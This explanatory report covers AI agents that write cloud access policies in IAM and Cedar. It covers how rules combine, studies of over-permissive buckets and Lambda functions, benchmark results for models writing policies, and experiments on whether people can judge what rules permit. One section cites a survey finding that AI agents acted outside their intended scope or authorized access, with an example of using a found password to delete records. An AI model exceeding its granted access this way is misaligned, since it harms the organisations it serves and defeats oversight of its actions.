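# Can Automated Reasoning Help People Judge What an Agent-Written Access Policy Permits?

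## What does an access policy say, and what does it permit?

An access policy is a set of formal rules that determines which requests a computer system allows. For example, it can specify which clerks may open an account or which programs may read a file. Programmers often write these rules into an application's own code. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) argue against this in *Cedar*, because a programmer can easily drop a "not" or nest the conditions wrongly, and an auditor has to read the application's code to find out who can do what. They propose writing the rules in a small separate language and having a dedicated program, the authorization engine, apply them to every request.

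AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) now write some of these policies, and a person, here called the overseer, has to approve, reject or audit the result. The overseer's difficulty comes from the way rules combine, so this section explains the rules first. Most of the research concerns two policy languages. Identity and Access Management (IAM) controls access inside Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Cedar is an open-source language, also from AWS, that developers build into their own applications.

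### The parts of a rule

An IAM policy contains one or more statements and is usually written in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. A Cedar policy set is a list of rules. The two look different but have nearly the same parts.

| Part | In an IAM statement | In a Cedar rule |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | `Effect`: Allow or Deny | `permit` or `forbid` |
| Who asks | `Principal` | `principal` |
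| What they want to do | `Action` | `action` |
| On what | `Resource` or `NotResource` | `resource` |
| In which circumstances | `Condition` | `when` and `unless` |

The principal may be a person, a program or a role that either can take on. When an IAM policy belongs to a user or role, that user or role is the principal, so a statement names the principal only when the policy belongs to a resource, such as a storage folder. The condition is optional. In one of AWS's sample policies, a statement lets a user list and fetch files from a store of confidential data if the user has signed in with a second factor, such as a phone code. Otherwise the statement does not apply. Another statement in the same sample lets the user change a password on the resource `*`, which stands for all resources. This is less alarming than it looks, because the operation changes only the password of whoever makes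 the request.

In Cedar, a rule that keeps unreleased songs for their owner could look like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"play", resource)
when { resource.unreleased }
unless { principal == resource.owner };
```

The words in round brackets are the rule's scope. A bare `principal` or `resource` matches anyone or anything. The rule applies only if every `when` clause is true and every `unless` clause is false, so this one blocks everyone except the owner. The owner still needs a separate `permit` to play anything, according to Cedar's documentation on a similar rule.

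### How rules combine

In both languages, the engine denies every request by default. A request succeeds only if at least one rule allows it and no matching rule denies it. The order of the rules makes no difference. AWS has proved these properties for Cedar's engine and states that IAM shares them. In IAM, though, the root user of an account starts with full access, according to AWS (2025), and other layers of policy, such as limits that an organisation sets for all its accounts, can also affect the decision.

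Cedar's documentation gives an example with four rules. Jane asks to view a holiday photo that belongs to Kevin and is tagged "Private". One rule lets Jane do anything with that photo. Another forbids anyone but the owner to view private photos. The other two rules do not apply, and the engine denies the request. A reader who stopped at the rule that names both Jane and the photo would wrongly conclude that she can view it.

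Cedar's designers defend this logic partly for its readability. Nothing overrides a `forbid`, so a reader can understand each one alone, as a guardrail. That seems right for `forbid` rules, but it is only partly true of `permit` rules, because what a `permit` grants depends on every `forbid` in the set, including any added later.

If a Cedar rule produces an error, for example because it refers to an attribute that a photo lacks, the engine skips that rule and evaluates the rest. The designers did not want adding one faulty rule to a hundred good ones to lock everybody out of an application. But a skipped `forbid` rule does not block the requests it was written to block. Cedar comes with a validator that checks rules against a description of the application's data and catches most such errors beforehand.

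### Requests and permit sets

A request is one attempted access: who asks, for which action, on which resource, in which circumstances. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, write it as a tuple (δ, a, r, e), with one letter for each of those four things. The permit set of a policy is the set of all requests that it allows once its rules work together. If *A* is the set of requests that match at least one allowing rule, and *D* the set of requests that match at least one denying rule, then

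permit set = *A* − *D*,

that is, everything in *A* that is not also in *D*.

Adding an allowing rule can never shrink the permit set, and adding a denying rule can never enlarge it. Deleting or narrowing a denying rule may open access that someone reading only the changed line would not think of, because the permission comes from another part of the policy.

### The musician's bucket

Vatsa and colleagues use an example small enough to work out by hand. A musician keeps files in a bucket, a storage container in Amazon's S3 service, and wants to make certain songs public. The musician starts from a policy with two statements. One allows anyone to read any object (S3's word for a stored file), and the other denies everyone permission to read any object. Here *A* and *D* are the same set, so *A* − *D* is empty and nobody can read anything.

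The musician then edits the denying statement, replacing `Resource` with `NotResource`, which matches every resource except those listed. The list has two entries, `mp3s/A1/*.mp3` and `lyrics/A1/*.txt`. (A real policy would start each entry with a prefix that identifies the bucket.) The allowing statement stays the same.

The new permit set is *A* minus *D*. *A* still contains every request, from anyone, to read any object. *D* now contains the requests to read an object whose name fits neither pattern. The permit set therefore contains requests from anyone to read objects whose names either begin with `mp3s/A1/` and end in `.mp3`, or begin with `lyrics/A1/` and end in `.txt`. A stranger can fetch `mp3s/A1/song.mp3` but not `mp3s/A2/song.mp3` or `mp3s/A1/cover.jpg`, because the denying statement matches requests for both. The stranger also cannot delete `mp3s/A1/song.mp3`, because no statement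 mentions deletion and so the default denial applies.

The public files are accessible only because the broad first statement allows access to them. The list of exceptions grants nothing. A reader who mistakes the two patterns in that list for permissions would be right about this policy by luck, but wrong about a policy without the first statement. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* gives a similar example, in which denying access to everything except the payroll folder does not give anyone access to that folder.

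Now suppose that the musician keeps unfinished work in a subfolder, as `mp3s/A1/unreleased/demo.mp3`. Anyone can read it, because an asterisk in IAM can stand for any run of characters, including slashes. The page on resources in AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* states this rule and gives an example in which `/*/test/*` matches `/1/2/test/3/object.jpg`. This may surprise people who work with files on a personal computer, where an asterisk in many programs stops at the next slash. IAM differs because S3 buckets have no real folders. AWS's *Organizing objects in the Amazon S3 console by using folders* explains that the console draws a folder wherever several object names share a beginning. The engine treats `unreleased/demo` as ordinary characters between `mp3s/A1/` and `.mp3`.

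A policy is over-permissive when its permit set contains requests that the owner did not mean to allow. Whether this policy is over-permissive therefore depends on whether the musician meant the demo to be public, and its text is the same in either case.

The musician also couldn't settle the matter by listing the permit set, because it includes names that no file has yet. S3 allows names of up to 1,024 bytes, and replacing the first asterisk with exactly twenty lowercase letters already gives about 2 × 10²⁸ names. Checking the files now in the bucket would help with today's demo, but not with one the musician uploads next month.

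### Comparing two policies

An overseer often has an old policy and a proposed new one, and wants to know what changes. The change consists of two sets: the requests that only the new policy allows, and the requests that only the old policy allows. If both sets are empty, the policies are equivalent. If the new policy allows extra requests and still allows all the old ones, it is broader; if it stops allowing some and adds none, it is narrower. If it adds some and stops allowing others, the policies are incomparable, meaning that neither is stricter than the other.

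Small edits to the musician's policy produce all of these relations.

| Edit | What anyone can then read | New policy compared with old |
|---|---|---|
| Replace both statements with one that allows reading the two patterns | The same files as before | Equivalent |
| Delete the denying statement | Every object in the bucket | Broader |
| Change the word Deny to Allow | Every object in the bucket | Broader |
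| Remove the lyrics from the list of exceptions | Only the songs in `mp3s/A1/` | Narrower |
| Change `mp3s/A1/` to `mp3s/A2/` | Songs from A2 in place of A1, and the lyrics | Incomparable |

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Rewriting the whole policy changes nothing, while changing one word publishes the entire bucket. (Even the equivalence in the top row holds only for the policy taken alone. If a separate policy lets the musician's studio software read everything, the original's denying statement blocks that software from the private files, and the rewritten version does not.)

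Experienced developers can get such comparisons wrong too. *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, AWS's announcement of tools for comparing Cedar policies, gives the example of a photo-sharing application with a single long rule. People may view and comment on photos they own, and on anyone's PNG or JPEG images that are not private. To make the rule easier to read, a developer splits it into three: owners may view and comment on their photos, anyone may do so with PNG and JPEG images, and no one may do so with private files. The new policy is narrower than the original, although it reads like a restatement. The third rule overrides the first as well as the second, so owners lose access to their own private photos.

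Cutler and colleagues describe a similar mistake in a to-do-list application. The original rules let every user create lists and see which lists they own, except that a `forbid` stops interns from creating any. A developer then moves the restriction on interns into the `permit`. The merged rule still stops interns from creating lists, but it also stops them from seeing which lists they own. In both cases, an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values make a logical formula true, can find the difference by searching for a request that one version allows and the other refuses.

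Vatsa and colleagues ran such comparisons on 546 pairs, each made up of an AWS policy and a mechanically altered copy. The copy was broader in 302 pairs, narrower in 48, incomparable in 44 and equivalent in 126; the other 26 comparisons timed out. Editing a policy's text can therefore produce any of the four outcomes. The proportions depend on how the researchers altered the policies, so they can't be used to estimate how often edits by people or agents have each effect.

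### Where agents write policies

Agents write policies in two situations. The more established one is software development. Every application on AWS needs IAM policies for the operations it performs, and developers who have a coding assistant write the application can have it write the policies too. Writing them by hand is laborious. *IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 20,000 distinct IAM actions across over 400 services, with new ones added every week. Some of the permissions an application needs do not appear in its code. For example, a program that uploads a file to an encrypted S3 bucket also needs permission to generate an encryption key, because S3 requests the key on the program's behalf. So developers often attach a policy that allows everything and put off narrowing it.

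The overseer of an agent-written access policy is usually a code reviewer. Developers commonly describe servers, networks, identities and access policies in files, and propose changes to those files through pull requests, which a colleague accepts or rejects. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines 349,975 such pull requests, opened in 49,241 code repositories between January 2025 and May 2026. Agents such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Codex help write these changes, sometimes under a human developer's name, so a reviewer may not know that an agent wrote the policy.

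The other situation concerns limits on an agent's own tools. An agent that handles customer complaints might have tools for looking up orders, sending emails and paying refunds, and something has to determine which of them it may use and how. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent can usually call every tool, whether or not the task needs it. Traditional software has a developer who can set an access policy, but an agent often has only a user who types a request and may know nothing about security.

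In AWS's AgentCore service, Cedar rules control which tools an agent can reach through a gateway. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* explains that a customer can type a requirement in English and have the service convert it to Cedar. For example, the service turns "Allow refund-agent to process refunds under $500" into a `permit` rule with a condition on the amount. The customer then has to check that the rule matches the requirement, but they quite likely chose English because they do not read Cedar.

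Even a simple rule can differ slightly from the requirement it is meant to enforce. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirement that refunds be "$500 or less", but the rule beneath it has the condition `amount < 500`, so the engine refuses a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows. The mistake is harmless, since it errs on the side of refusal, but it is easy to overlook because the rule is well formed and has the right user, tool and number.

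In both situations the overseer receives a text but has to judge the permit set. Before approving a policy, even one with valid syntax and sensible-looking rules, the overseer needs to know whether it allows any request that the owner would refuse, and whether it refuses any that the work requires. In the musician's case, one request the owner would refuse is a stranger's attempt to play `mp3s/A1/unreleased/demo.mp3`, a file that the policy never mentions by name.

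## How often do policies permit more than their owners meant?

To count over-permissive policies, a researcher has to know what each one permits and what its owner wanted. Owners rarely write down what they wanted, and as with the musician's `demo.mp3`, researchers can't tell from the policy's text. They therefore use a proxy for intent: whether the open files look private, whether a program needs the permissions it holds, or whether a policy meets a written requirement. Their estimates depend heavily on which proxy they choose.

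### Open storage buckets

The early large counts are of S3 buckets, since anyone with an internet connection can check whether a bucket is open. Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *There’s a Hole in that Bucket!*, first had to guess the buckets' names, because no public directory lists them. They varied English words and short letter combinations, and added names from popular websites and from records of internet address lookups. Of about 8.8 million candidates, 240,461 turned out to be real buckets. The researchers then tested whether a stranger could list the files in each one, read a random sample of them, and add a new file. (The new file warned the owner about the problem.)

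Strangers could list the files in 14.2% of the buckets, read at least some files in 11.4% and add files in 2.7%. (The paper's introduction gives somewhat lower percentages than its results section.) S3 already made new buckets private by default, so somebody had given strangers access to each of these, deliberately or not.

Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021), in *Stratosphere*, objected that this kind of guessing mostly finds unusually short names, of three or four characters. They trained programs to guess names from known bucket names, much as password crackers learn how people choose passwords. Using these programs and other sources, they found 2.1 million buckets at Amazon, Google and Alibaba. Anyone could list the files in about 173,000 of them (roughly 8%, although the paper gives 13%).

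Many owners make their buckets public on purpose, to host websites or share data. So the researchers searched the file names for 60 patterns typical of sensitive material, such as private keys and database dumps, and found matches in 10.6% of the public buckets. If every bucket with a match was public by mistake and every other public bucket was deliberate, then under 1% of the 2.1 million buckets exposed files by mistake. If every public bucket was a mistake, the share is about 8%. Neither assumption is believable, and the scan data are not enough to determine where the true share falls between these two figures.

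Cable and colleagues found 11,753 private AWS buckets that let outsiders read their access control list, an older and simpler way of granting permissions in S3. In 636 of them (5.4%), anyone could also change the permissions. A stranger cannot read the files in such a bucket, but can grant everyone the right to read them. It is hard to see why an owner would want this. Only about 1% of the private AWS buckets had a readable list, so the 5.4% may not hold for the rest.

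Warnings did not always help. In 4,769 public buckets, Cable and colleagues found messages from outsiders, most of them telling the owner that anyone could write to the bucket. In 46% of cases the owner kept uploading files afterwards, for between a week and eight years. Cable and colleagues conclude that these owners had not noticed the messages. Some may have had a program that uploaded files automatically and nobody who checked the result.

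The two scans found thousands of wrong permissions, but they are too old to show how common such permissions are today.

### Permissions that programs do not need

A newer approach compares a program's permissions with its code. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) examined 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small pieces of code, called functions, on demand. They collected the applications from GitHub, the code-sharing site, in October 2025 and kept only those whose configuration files included an IAM policy.

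The tool PrivLess reads a function's source code and finds each call to an AWS service. It looks up the minimum permissions each call requires, then compares the combined set with what the developer granted. Some required permissions, such as permission to write logs, don't appear in the code, so PrivLess also keeps certain granted permissions that fit the function's behavior.

By this measure, 47.7% of the applications had more permissions than they needed. The median application held 9 permissions and required 1. (The averages are far higher, because one wildcard can add thousands of permissions, and the paper gives two different sets of them.)

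One of the applications manages a to-do list with five functions and a single database table. Its policy allows querying, scanning, reading, adding, updating and deleting items, but each function needs only one of these six operations. The function that displays the tasks needs to scan the table, but the policy also lets it delete every item. The developer probably wanted the application as a whole to perform most of these operations. The excess comes from giving all five functions the same policy, as 88.6% of the applications did. Only 6.6% had a separate policy for each function and no shared one.

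Wildcards, the asterisks that match many names, account for much of the rest. They stood for actions in 23.3% of the applications. The pattern `s3:*`, for example, covers 106 operations, from reading a file to deleting a bucket. Wildcards stood for resources in 79.8% of the applications, and 354 applications had a bare `*` as the resource. Seven applications allowed every action on every resource. A reviewer can see what such a policy permits without a solver, and is unlikely to have misunderstood it.

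These figures compare permissions with what an application needs, which can differ from what its owner intended. A developer may grant a permission for a feature planned for next month. The tool also counts excess actions but not excess resources, so an application that is allowed to read every bucket in the account when it needs only one may appear to have no excess permissions. And open-source projects on GitHub may be more careless than companies' systems, or include more demonstrations that nobody uses with real data. The finding that nearly half were too broad is good evidence about published configurations, but weaker evidence about companies' own accounts.

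### What companies report about their agents

The figures for permissions that agents themselves hold come from surveys. In 2026 the research firm Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents. According to Cequence, they all worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or evaluating agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an agent had acted outside its intended scope in 65% of these organisations. That total includes near misses. About 29% of respondents reported a measurable effect on the organisation, and about 36% had caught the problem before it did material harm.

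The category is also broad. According to TechInformed, it covered actions outside an agent's "intended scope or authorized access". The survey's 65% therefore includes both an agent that deletes a customer record because its over-permissive policy allows it and an agent that deletes the record with a password it found in a file, even though the second agent's own policy may be sound.

The gap between confidence and practice is more relevant here. While 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 32.7% followed the principle of least privilege, giving each agent only the permissions its work requires. Even if everyone who followed the principle was also confident, at least 61% of respondents trusted permissions that they had not limited in this way. According to Cequence, most of the remaining organisations relied on broad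 standing permissions that they reviewed periodically, rarely or never.

This looks like misjudgement, but nobody inspected the agents' permissions, so the confident majority may sometimes have been right. That majority also includes people who were only "somewhat confident", and the survey's sponsor benefits from alarming answers. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports a similar gap in a larger survey of 1,100 technology and security decision-makers. Of these, 84% believed they could see how AI systems reached their data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took.

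### Mistakes and shortcuts

A policy can grant excessive permissions even when nobody has misread it. Yeboah-Duako and Datta suggest that developers use wildcards to get an application running sooner, and that some choose one policy for all functions knowing the risk. AWS advises customers to begin with managed policies, which are ready-made policies for common needs, and to narrow permissions later. For ten small test applications, Filieri and colleagues computed the tightest combination of managed policies that would cover each application's needs. These combinations still allowed 51 times as many actions as necessary on average. A developer choosing managed policies by hand would probably allow even more.

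Owners may find the shortcut more tempting with agents, because they often don't know in advance what an agent will need. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that organisations put off restricting an agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." When the survey asked respondents for their two main controls on AI, a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, fewer than chose any other option.

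A policy can also become too broad after someone has approved it. A pattern such as `s3:*` covers every operation the service offers, including those that AWS adds later. AWS added 1,760 operations across its services in 2025, according to Filieri and colleagues. An overseer who correctly judged what the policy permitted at approval may therefore be wrong about what it permits now.

In a few incidents the owner's intention is known. In December 2021 AWS mistakenly added one action, `s3:GetObject`, to its managed policy for the role that its support service uses in customers' accounts, as Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount. AWS, which designed the policy language, wanted the role to see only metadata about stored files, but the added action lets a role read the files themselves.

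Resource patterns can also grant unintended access. In the breach at the American bank Capital One, a wildcard in place of specific buckets gave a role access to more than 700 buckets, including some that the program using the role was not supposed to reach. The problem can also involve write access. Continella and colleagues note that in February 2018, a bucket holding files for one of the *Los Angeles Times*'s web pages allowed anyone to upload files and overwrite existing ones, which the newspaper presumably did not intend.

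None of the field measurements record whether a person or a model wrote each policy. The two bucket scans predate coding agents. The Lambda applications were on GitHub in late 2025, when many developers already used AI assistants, so models may have written some of their policies, but the study does not separate those from the rest. Researchers have therefore had to measure how often models grant too much access by asking them to write policies.

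### Policies written by models

*Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, 2025) describes the oldest of the four experiments here, which tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The researchers started with 47 IAM policies. Forty came from AWS user forums, where people had posted them for feedback or help, and the researchers wrote the other seven. A software engineer described each policy in plain English, and GPT-4 wrote a new policy from the description. A solver then compared the permit sets of the original and the new policy.

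In most cases, each of the two policies allowed requests that the other refused. The researchers inspected the new policies, judged them too broad, and blamed the vague descriptions. In their example, the model is told to let Alice read objects "in the public bucket" and has to guess the bucket's name. GPT-4 did better in most cases when the engineer instead used a stricter notation, with lines such as `ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/`.

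So part of the error came from the request rather than the model. A person who approves a policy because it seems to match a loose instruction has the same problem, since several permit sets may fit the instruction equally well. The originals are also an imperfect standard, because some came from people who were asking the forum what was wrong with their policy.

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, tested much stronger models on more precise requirements. Their test has 375 invented scenarios from 44 domains, such as invoice approval. For each scenario, the model gets an English description and a list of the available data, and has to write a Cedar policy. A solver then runs a set of checks on the policy, typically about seven. Some test that the policy allows nothing beyond what the requirement permits, and others test that it allows what it must. A policy counts as correct only if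 it passes them all.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are models from 2026, and their developers have already released successors. Each model had one attempt per scenario and got no feedback.

| Result | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that are valid Cedar | 97.9% | 100% |
| Policies that pass every check | 33.6% | 30.7% |
| Failed checks for excess access | 35.7% | 39.6% |
| Failed checks for missing access | 20.3% | 12.4% |

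The two models almost always wrote valid Cedar, but about two-thirds of their policies were wrong, so valid syntax is poor evidence that a policy is correct. Both models failed checks for excess access more often than checks for missing access, by a factor of about three for Claude Opus 5.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a payment system. Finance managers may issue payments only during business hours. They may pay only approved invoices, unless they are on the company's own network, where approval is not required. A natural way to write this, in simplified form, is one rule for the ordinary case and one for the exception:

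```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { principal.manager && context.officeHours
       && resource.approved };

permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { principal.manager && context.officeNetwork };
```

The second rule does not mention business hours, so a manager on the company network can pay any invoice at midnight, approved or not. The requirement lifted only the need for approval. For a finance manager there are eight combinations of time, network and approval, and this policy handles six correctly. Someone who tested a few likely cases could easily miss the other two. One fix is to add a `forbid` rule that blocks all payments outside business hours.

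The low scores may partly reflect how the test was designed. The scenarios are synthetic and full of exceptions of this kind, and a single failed check makes the whole policy count as wrong. The checks came from AutoCedar, an earlier system that uses another language model, GPT-5.5, and people reviewed only a sample of them, so the test may reject a reasonable reading of an ambiguous requirement. Still, the requirements are far more explicit than a typical instruction to a coding assistant, so it would be unwise to assume that models do better in everyday use.

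Training changes the results a great deal. After training on about 5,400 similar scenarios, two much smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B, reached 46.9% and 48.0%. In a separate test, the researchers invented one organisation with a fixed set of data and six actions, and trained the 9B model on 1,024 of its requirements. The model then wrote correct policies for 243 of 256 new requirements (95%), compared with 8% before that training. Error rates from a general test may therefore be a poor guide to those of a model that a company has adapted to its own rules, and could be too high or too low.

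Access policies are often part of larger infrastructure files. In *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code*, Hase, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write such files for 458 tasks. The models dated from July 2024 to December 2025 and were mostly small or inexpensive, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1-codex-mini. The researchers ran the files through Checkov, a program that checks configuration files against a list of rules for recommended security settings. A typical file broke five to fifteen of the rules.

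This is weaker evidence of excess access than it sounds. Checkov's rules cover more than permissions, about 70% of the violations had one of its two lowest severity ratings, and the list doesn't reflect what any particular owner wants. Newer models did not have fewer violations in total. GPT-5-mini had the most, 3,925, and CodeLlama, from 2024, had the fewest, 2,227. But newer models described more resources, which gave them more opportunities to break a rule, and their files less often had the syntax errors that stop Checkov from examining a file.

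### Too narrow to work

The experiments so far compared policies with a standard on paper, but Filieri and colleagues ran real programs under the policies. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, the source code of ten small applications, each in four programming languages. They asked for a policy that would let the application run, but not for the narrowest one. They repeated every request five times, and varied what they told the model about resources and whether they included unrelated files from the project.

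| Instruction about resources | Runs that worked, code only | Runs that worked, with unrelated files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 19% |
| Fill in all names, and use `*` if unsure | 90% | 83% |
| Always use `*` | 90% | 88% |

With no instruction, most of the policies were useless. The model often left a placeholder such as `${BucketName}` instead of a bucket name, so the application could not reach its files. One application needed permission to generate an encryption key, which was not apparent from the code, and the model included that permission in only 1 of 120 attempts.

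The policies were not very broad in the actions they allowed, with about 1.5 times the minimum number on average. The researchers work for AWS, which offers their tool, IAM Policy Autopilot. The tool derives policies from source code by fixed rules. Its policies allowed 2.2 to 4.4 times the minimum number of actions, depending on the programming language, and worked for nine of the ten applications. These figures count only actions, not the resources they apply to. The model's success rate rose from 25% to 90% once the researchers told it to use `*` for resources, either when unsure or always. An application that should read one bucket may then be able to read every bucket in the account, even though the number of actions stays the same.

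The team also tested a larger application, a chatbot with 12 separately tested components. When allowed to use wildcards, the model wrote policies that worked in all five attempts for 11 of them. For the twelfth, it incorrectly guessed the pattern of a configuration setting's name, which locked the component out in four of five attempts. For this application, the model's policies allowed 1.4 times as many actions as the tool's, largely because of patterns such as `bedrock-agentcore:*`, which covers 148 actions. The chatbot's own developers had written policies that allowed 1.6 times as many actions as the tool's, although they may have been covering features that the tests did not exercise.

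These results differ from the payment example, where the models mostly allowed too much, but the tasks were also different. In the AWS experiment, the model had to work out which permissions a program needs, and it missed some. The Cedar experiment required it to preserve every restriction in a text, and it left some out. When a program lacks a permission, it stops with an error message, and its developer or a coding agent adds what is missing, perhaps with a wildcard. A program with an unnecessary permission runs normally, so ordinary testing will tend to fix missing permissions and leave excess ones in place.

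### How model-written policies go wrong

Wildcards are the most visible way to broaden a policy, because the reader can see the asterisk even without seeing the 148 actions it covers. Nothing in the policy shows that a condition was left out. Vatsal Gupta, a security engineer at Apple who studies these errors independently, told SecurityWeek for its article *Silent Drift* that models often omit limits by region, department or owner, so a rule meant for one group applies to everyone. He said they also make temporary access permanent by leaving out a time window or an approval. Gupta gives no counts, but the payment example has the same fault.

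Gupta also finds that models write an exception but omit the restriction it belongs to. Because requests are denied by default, this does harm only when another rule allows what the missing restriction would have blocked. In other cases a model gets the action wrong, for instance by translating a limit on deleting files into a limit on another operation.

An invented attribute can make a policy too narrow or too broad, depending on the kind of rule it appears in. Filieri and colleagues found conditions on `redshift-data:DbName`, a plausible-sounding property for AWS's Redshift database service that does not exist. A rule with such a condition usually never applies. None of the policies in their tests contained a deny rule, so the error made policies too narrow. In a deny rule, the same condition would usually fail to block access that the owner meant to block.

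Cedar's validator can catch an invented attribute, but it does not flag a policy that permits the midnight payments. Both payment rules use real attributes in the correct form, and a policy is valid with or without the condition on business hours.

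## Can people tell what a policy permits by reading it?

The overseer therefore has to catch mistakes like the midnight payments. Jayasundara, Arachchilage and Russello (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 49 publications on tools for writing access policies and concluded that a human expert still has to verify automatically generated policies. This advice assumes that the expert can see what is wrong. Most experiments that test this assumption used file permissions or formal rules for robots, and few used cloud policies.

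### Rules that contradict each other

Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, asked 54 students of technical subjects, none of whom had worked as a system administrator, to manage the file server of an imaginary music department. In one task, a teaching assistant called Jana cannot edit a handout. Jana belongs to two groups. One rule allows the first group to edit the file, and another forbids the second group from editing it. When the rules conflict, Windows applies the denial. Many students added a rule that allowed Jana personally to edit the file, saw it appear in the Windows dialog box, and assumed they had finished. The group's denial still applied, so Jana could not edit the file.

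Each student worked under one of three conditions. Some used the ordinary Windows dialog, which lists rules. Others used the Expandable Grid, a table with users along the top, files down the side, and colored squares that show what each user can do. The rest used the grid with a different logic, in which a rule about one person overrides a rule about that person's group.

| Task | Windows dialog | Grid, Windows logic | Grid, specific rule wins |
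|---|---|---|---|
| Give Jana access despite a group's denial | 44% | 11% | 89% |
| The same for another user, Pablo | 39% | 22% | 72% |
| Add Charles to a barred group but keep his own access | 0% | 6% | 56% |
| The reverse: let the group's denial override Kent's own access | 78% | 88% | 50% |
| Keep Lance out of a folder when his group may read one file in it | 0% | 39% | 94% |
| The reverse: let Adria in | 39% | 83% | 61% |
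| All six tasks | 33% | 42% | 70% |

The grid alone raised overall accuracy by 8 percentage points, and changing the logic raised it by another 29, so the logic mattered more than the display, at least in these tasks. But students had to fix permissions as well as understand them. With the grid and the Windows logic, Jana's square stayed red however often a student clicked on it. Those students could see that Jana had no access, but only 11% managed to restore it. Their low score reflects trouble fixing the policy more than trouble reading it. For students who used the dialog, the two are hard to separate.

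In IAM and Cedar, too, a rule that denies access overrides one that allows it, so the Jana and Charles tasks are relevant to them. The Lance task is less relevant because it involves an exception in Windows, where a rule about a particular file overrides a rule about its folder. IAM and Cedar have no such exception, which should make them somewhat easier to predict. The experimenters told students that rules combine, but not how, whereas a developer who works with IAM has probably learned that denials take precedence.

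The Kent task is a good argument for keeping the Windows logic. Half the students failed the task when specific rules took precedence, and that failure can leave a person with access that the group's denial was meant to end. In the Charles task, a failure under the Windows logic locks someone out, and that person will probably complain.

*Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2008) describes an earlier experiment with 36 people that compared the grid with the Windows dialog on nine kinds of task, each at two sizes. *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep* (Bauer, 2009) reports that the grid did better in 13 of the 18 comparisons and the dialog in three. In two comparisons, nobody succeeded with the dialog, while 61% and 89% succeeded with the grid. That grid also applied a different logic, in which the newest rule took precedence,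 so the experiment could not determine how much the display itself had helped.

### Judging everything that a set of rules allows

In some robotics experiments, people have had to judge whether a set of rules allows anything it should not, much as the overseer must. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what a system must do and when. Each set of rules usually permitted many routes, and participants had to say whether every permitted route would win, some permitted route would lose, or no route could satisfy the rules.

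Participants judged whether a rule set was sound correctly 45% of the time on average. Half of the rule sets were sound, so a person who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50% but caught no faults. Participants were usually right about the sound rule sets, but more than half of their answers were wrong when the rules permitted a losing route. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it.

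The rules appeared as formulas, decision trees, or English indented to show the structure. People tended to prefer the English, but they were not significantly more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle.

Thirteen participants already knew formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. They tended to score somewhat higher than the others, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Asking an organisation's most experienced reviewer how sure they are may therefore reveal little about whether they are right, although thirteen people is a small sample.

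Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tried to help people by making them work through examples. Participants in two of the three groups had to draw three routes that obeyed the rules and won before approving a set of rules, or one route that obeyed the rules and lost before rejecting it. One of these two groups also had software that rejected any route that broke the rules. The third group answered without having to draw routes.

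The people who drew routes spent 36 to 40 minutes on the task, compared with 20 for the others, and were right 66% and 67% of the time, compared with 62%. The difference was not statistically significant. There were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would have given 50%. (These averages leave out eight people who gave up.)

People who wrongly approved faulty rules had often understood them well enough to draw three winning routes that obeyed them, but missed a route that obeyed them and lost. An overseer can make the same mistake by testing a policy only with requests that ought to succeed. One participant imagined that the robot was trying to get caught, and looked for a way it could. That seems a better habit for reviewing permissions too, but the experiment did not measure whether it helped.

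People's inclination to approve may depend on the task. Siu and colleagues also found signs of it when they reanalysed data from another study, but people in the follow-up were not significantly worse at judging faulty rules than sound ones. Where the inclination exists, it does more harm when more of the policies are faulty, and about two-thirds of the Cedar policies that Zhou and colleagues' models wrote were faulty.

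### Understanding a single rule

People do better with one short rule. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate short formulas into English from linear temporal logic, a related notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Two groups of students, 57 and 11 people, got 23% and 24% of their translations wrong, and 29 researchers who knew the logic got 15% wrong. Writing a formula from an English sentence was harder. Both groups of students got 47% wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong.

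The researchers also judged whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. In 116 such answers, Greenman and colleagues found only four errors they could trace to a misconception. This task resembles checking whether a policy lets Alice read one named file, while checking whether it lets anyone read anything they shouldn't is more like the task in the robot experiments. The comparison is rough because the experiments had different participants and notations, but it makes sense that checking one case is easier than ruling out every bad one.

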